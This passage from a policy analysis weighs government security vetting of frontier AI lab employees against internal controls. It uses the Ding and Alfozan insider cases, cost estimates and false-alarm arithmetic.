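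Finally, vetting gets out of date. Someone whom an agency clears in 2027 might have new debts, a new partner abroad or a new employer by 2030. The existing rules let agencies reuse earlier checks for different lengths of time:

| Situation | How long the earlier approval or check is useful |
|---|---|
| Someone stops needing secrets but stays with the same employer | Up to 5 years after the investigation under the executive order, though LawAI says contractors' staff need a new clearance after 24 months without access |
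| Someone leaves a government job | Up to 2 years, if the investigation is less than 5 years old and a record check is clean |
| Someone has an interim clearance | Normally up to 1 year |
| A cleared person temporarily needs a higher level | Up to 180 days |

Continuous vetting could keep the files current, but the government would then be monitoring the bank records and travel of people who might never see classified information. An employer also has to confirm that an employee still needs eligibility before starting a reinvestigation, and a lab with no classified work couldn't confirm that.

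The lab's buildings and computers would not go out of date the way staff clearances would. An agency that seriously expected to need a frontier lab could first agree on a secure site and a contract, then use the contract to decide whom to clear. Researchers who thought they might join could prepare their own records of addresses, travel and foreign contacts, which would save time later without giving the government anything yet.

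## What would government vetting add to a lab's own screening, and at what cost?

A lab with no classified work could accept the government's offer to help vet its staff even if nobody expected a takeover. Its managers would want to know what an agency could discover about an engineer that their own security staff couldn't. They would also want to compare the cost of vetting with the cost of tighter controls on the model weights, which work against ordinary thieves as well as spies.

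### What the government can look up

The government's main advantage is its intelligence files. If the NSA intercepts a message in which a foreign officer names an engineer, no private investigator will see it. Without a vetting scheme, an agency that already suspects someone at a lab can still warn the company. But a scheme would give the agency a list of employees, so it might also recognise a name in its files that it had never connected with AI.

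The government also keeps visa applications and records of when people fly in and out of the country. A lab can ask about foreign trips but can't check the answers against border records. However, it's hard to tell from border records alone why someone traveled. Many foreign-born engineers go home every year to see their parents, and a family visit looks the same in the files as a meeting with an investor.

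The FBI matches criminal records by fingerprint nationwide, so it can find a conviction that a private firm missed by searching the wrong county. This mostly helps against ordinary thieves, since foreign services can pick recruits with clean records.

Foreigners who become permanent residents have already been through fingerprint and security checks. Repeating those checks for a new employer may reveal nothing new. Linwei Ding of Google and Abdulrahman Alfozan of OpenAI were both permanent residents.

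### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding moved to the United States from China in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The secrets concerned the chips, networking equipment and software in Google's AI supercomputers, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

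Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that copying the files would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at the trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reported. Ding is appealing. Senator Banks cited the espionage conviction in his October letter to the Pentagon, after Chhabria had thrown it out.

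| Date | Warning sign | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, at hiring | None reported | Nobody |
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Copied more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account | Google, from its network monitoring |
| About June 2022 | Discussed becoming technology chief of a Chinese start-up | Google or an agency, if he had disclosed it |
| Late 2022 | Visited the start-up in China | Border officials, who would see the trip but not its purpose |
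| Early 2023 | Was founding his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive | Someone checking Chinese business records, perhaps |
| 2023 | Had an intern use his badge while he was in China | Google, by comparing badge records with camera footage |
| Late 2023 | Applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai | An intelligence agency, perhaps |
| December 2023 | Downloaded the files to his own computer, then resigned within two weeks | Hard for anyone, since the files were already in his personal account |

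A government check in 2019 would probably have cleared him. Immigration officials had a chance to review his case before he became a permanent resident in 2021, and they evidently found no reason to refuse him.

Continuous vetting might have done better, but not in time to prevent the theft. He made his first upload on 21 May 2022, and the earliest Chinese job talks that prosecutors described took place around June. An agency watching for foreign ties would have found nothing until he was already copying files. It could still have limited the damage, because he kept copying files for most of another year.

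Google used guards, cameras, badge-controlled floors and software that logged certain data transfers, according to the Justice Department's 2024 indictment. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that, according to prosecutors, Ding still moved a large amount of information out without setting off an alarm. He also didn't tell Google about either Chinese company. A federal questionnaire would have made a false answer about them a crime, which might have deterred him.

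His lawyers described him as an ordinary Silicon Valley employee planning his own business. They said he had copied personal notes to remember his work, and that prosecutors had no evidence he had passed the files to anyone, according to The Wire China (2026). The jury rejected their explanation for the copying. But if he stole for his own start-up, a search of intelligence files for foreign agents might not have found his name.

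### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to ask for a delay.

The table gives the prosecutors' account, which no jury has tested.

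| Date | Alleged warning sign | Who could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout 2025 and 2026 | Frequent WhatsApp contact with a member of the Saudi royal family | An investigator who asked about foreign contacts, possibly at hiring; perhaps an intelligence agency |
| May 2026 | Agreed that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did | An intelligence agency, perhaps |
| Mid-August to 16 September 2026 | Asked an internal AI tool about meeting rooms and calendars | OpenAI, from its logs |
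| September 2026 | Recorded dozens of conversations at OpenAI | OpenAI, by searching its rooms |
| September 2026 | Appeared near an executive conference room almost a dozen times | OpenAI, from cameras elsewhere in the building |
| 13 September 2026 | Last edited a list headed "Riyadh tasks" | Nobody without access to his private notes |
| 28 September 2026 | Hid a recorder behind a television | OpenAI, which found it two days later |
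| 5 October 2026 | Returned to look for it | OpenAI, on a camera it had since added |
| Before his arrest on 9 October | Booked a one-way flight to Riyadh for 12 October | The government, perhaps, from airline data |

Alfozan would almost certainly have passed a record check when OpenAI hired him in July 2025. He had no criminal record and had been a permanent resident since September 2020, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. His lawyers said he had lived in the United States for 15 years, and his LinkedIn profile listed earlier jobs at Meta and Microsoft.

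A full investigation might have found the OpenAI defendant's contact with a Saudi royal, because prosecutors say the two were in touch throughout 2025. But the Saudi royal family has thousands of members, and knowing one isn't evidence of spying. An adjudicator might have asked some questions and approved him. UA.News' *US prosecutors reveal OpenAI case defendant’s contacts with Saudi prince* (2026) notes that prosecutors did not allege the royal told him to plant the device or steal anything.

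Even under government vetting, the OpenAI employee accused of planting a secret recording device might not have had a full investigation if the scheme reserved those for people who can copy model weights. Forlini (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that he worked on OpenAI's platform for AI agents. The company said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

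OpenAI's own controls worked in part, since a specialist team found the recorder during a sweep of the room. But *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that prosecutors later said they had found recordings from throughout September, so the engineer had apparently been recording for weeks before the sweep. Nobody is reported to have acted on his questions to the internal tool while he was asking them.

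Even after the discovery, he entered the room again. Forlini calls this a continued breakdown in security. OpenAI told her that it had restricted his access and had worked with the FBI on when to dismiss him, to avoid disrupting the investigation. The camera was not yet in the room when he allegedly hid the recorder, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). Without the footage from 5 October, prosecutors would have a weaker case.

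The case has looked less like espionage since the arrest. In November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one device and found trade-secret material on his computer. The investigation continues, so prosecutors may add charges.

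No court has found that either man worked for a foreign government, so the two cases are poor tests of the intelligence files, which are most likely to help when a foreign officer has discussed or paid a recruit. Outsiders also don't hear about applicants whom a lab turned away after a warning. The cases do show that record checks can easily miss people who later take or record a company's secrets.

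### A programme for a lab of 4,000 people

A hypothetical lab has 4,000 employees. A government agency checks the records of the 2,000 who can use unreleased models or read sensitive code. Of these, the 200 who can copy model weights or authorize others to do so also go through a full investigation. The lab relies on private background checks for the other 2,000.

Congress has set no fee for vetting lab staff, so any estimate must be based on prices from other programmes. The port card costs $124, and DHS spends about $550 to process each nomination for a private-sector clearance. The table uses an assumed cost of $6,000 for the investigation itself, which is a round number chosen for illustration, not an official price. It uses the same amount for the agency's follow-up of each alarm from the record check.

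| Item | People | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record check | 2,000 | $124 | $248,000 |
| Processing | 200 | $550 | $110,000 |
| Full investigation | 200 | $6,000, assumed | $1,200,000 |
| Following up alarms | 41 | $6,000, assumed | $246,000 |
| Total | | | $1,804,000 |

At $10,000 per investigation, the total would be about $2.8 million. Either sum is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model. The estimate leaves out continuous vetting, appeals and a search of intelligence files. That search is the best reason to involve the government, and the port card fee doesn't cover it.

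### One spy and forty false alarms

The table assumes that the agency checks 2,000 people, two of whom are foreign agents, and that the check catches half of all agents and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest staff. On average, the check will flag one agent and about 40 of the 1,998 honest employees, which gives the table's 41 alarms. A flagged person therefore has only a 1 in 41 chance of being an agent, even though the check correctly clears 98 percent of honest staff.

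False alarms outnumber the one correct alarm because almost everyone at the lab is honest. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies has a good estimate of how many spies work at frontier labs, so it helps to test the result under different assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Agents flagged | Honest staff flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40 | 1 in 41 |
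| 20 agents instead of 2 | 10 | 40 | 1 in 5 |
| 0.2 percent of honest staff flagged | 1 | 4 | 1 in 5 |
| Only the 200 most sensitive jobs checked, with both agents in them | 1 | 4 | 1 in 5 |
| No agents | 0 | 40 | None |

Foreign intelligence services would probably target the most sensitive jobs. If they do, vetting only the people in those jobs would cut false alarms by nine-tenths and still catch the same agent. This is a reason to match the depth of vetting to each employee's access.

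A second check would remove most of the false alarms, but it would also miss some agents the first check had caught. Suppose the agency fully investigates all 41 people, and the investigation has the same error rates as the first check but errs independently of it. It would wrongly reject about one honest employee instead of 40. But it would also clear the agent half the time, so the two checks together would catch only one agent in four.

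Managers could also put too much trust in staff who pass. Before the record check, a randomly chosen employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an agent. One of the 1,959 people who pass is still an agent, so the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000. That reduction wouldn't justify letting vetted staff copy model weights without a colleague's approval.

### Hiring and speed

The delay could cost a lab more than the checks do. CBS News reports that OpenAI paid Alfozan $385,000 a year and gave him $2.2 million in equity when he joined. Suppose the lab fills 40 of its 200 most sensitive jobs each year, and the new employees do half their normal work during the average 243-day wait for a Top Secret decision. At Alfozan's salary, the lab would lose about $5.1 million of work a year, nearly three times the estimated cost of the vetting. The loss would fall to about $1.6 million if the agency met the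 government's 75-day goal.

Foreign researchers would probably face most of the suspicion, because of their relatives and travel abroad. Just Security notes that individual companies don't publish how many foreign researchers they employ. If the hypothetical lab matched the 2023 estimate for leading AI researchers, about 70 percent of its 2,000 vetted employees, or 1,400, would have been born or educated abroad. If all 40 false alarms involved these employees, about one in 35 of them would be wrongly suspected.

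Some researchers might leave because of the vetting. If 1 percent of the 1,400 did, the lab would lose 14 researchers to catch one agent. There is no good evidence on how many would leave. Most might accept a quick, private check, especially if their US-born colleagues had to pass it too.

Staff who left would have other places to go. Just Security cites MacroPolo's finding that 72 percent of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions, so the United States has many to lose. China recruits through programmes such as Qiming and has approached leading researchers who have no ties to the country. Other governments recruit too. Prosecutors say that the Saudi royal repeatedly asked Alfozan to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he replied he would stay at OpenAI until his stock vested.

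Vetting could help foreign staff in one situation. If the Commerce Department restricted another model, officials would examine the résumé in each foreign employee's licence application to assess the risk that the employee would pass technology abroad. A recent favourable vetting result might speed up the application, if the department agreed to accept it.

### What the same effort buys inside the lab

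At Alfozan's salary, $1.8 million would pay four or five engineers for a year, not counting equity. They could spend that year reducing what each employee can access.

OpenAI staff had been asking for this for years, according to a Reuters report that NDTV published. Five people familiar with the company's practices said that most of its code was in a single repository. Anyone who could open it could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own job. The company also kept research notes on Slack and the code-sharing site GitHub, where some employees feared a thief could find them. When OpenAI disclosed the hidden recorder, several former employees said they weren't surprised.

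Some who complained came to think that managers cared more about keeping up with rivals than about security. Will DePue, who resigned as a researcher in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, described his worries about Chinese infiltration in a 2023 memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories, and that the shared one doesn't contain model weights. Most of the critics were anonymous, and outsiders can't check either side's account. But OpenAI and one of the critics both said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work. One source also said that in August an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, which would be a much bigger investment than the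 vetting programme above.

To compare access limits with vetting, suppose the invented lab's two agents are equally likely to hold any of the 2,000 jobs. The chance that at least one of them can copy the weights is then about one in five. Vetting that catches half of all agents would cut this to about one in ten. Cutting the number of people who can copy the weights from 200 to 50 would lower it to about one in 20, without falsely accusing anyone. Doing both would lower it to about one in 40. Once access was limited, a patient foreign service would aim for the remaining 50 jobs, so the lab should vet those people especially carefully.

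Requiring a second person's approval would protect the weights even from an agent whom the vetting missed. If two of the 200 were agents and a computer picked each approver at random from the other 199, one agent's request would reach the other only about once in 200 times. The safeguard works only if the requester can't choose the approver and the approver understands the request. It would also slow legitimate work, and a tired colleague may approve almost any request.

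Logging produces false alarms too. In a year with 250 working days, 2,000 employees work a total of 500,000 days. If the software wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of those days, security staff will get 500 false alarms a year, or two every working day. But they can often clear one up by asking a manager what a file was for, whereas an unresolved government alert can hold up someone's career for months. Logging works only if the software raises an alarm and someone looks at it, and the software raised none while Ding was copying files.

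These controls also work against intruders who aren't employees. In July 2026 three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them for reporting it. Government vetting of those employees would not have prevented the break-in, because the intruders were outsiders using the employees' accounts.

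Technical controls do little to protect what people say aloud. An engineer whom the lab properly invited to a meeting could remember the plans discussed there and repeat them to a foreign officer without touching a file. The lab might never know, and the only warning could be a report in an intelligence agency's files.
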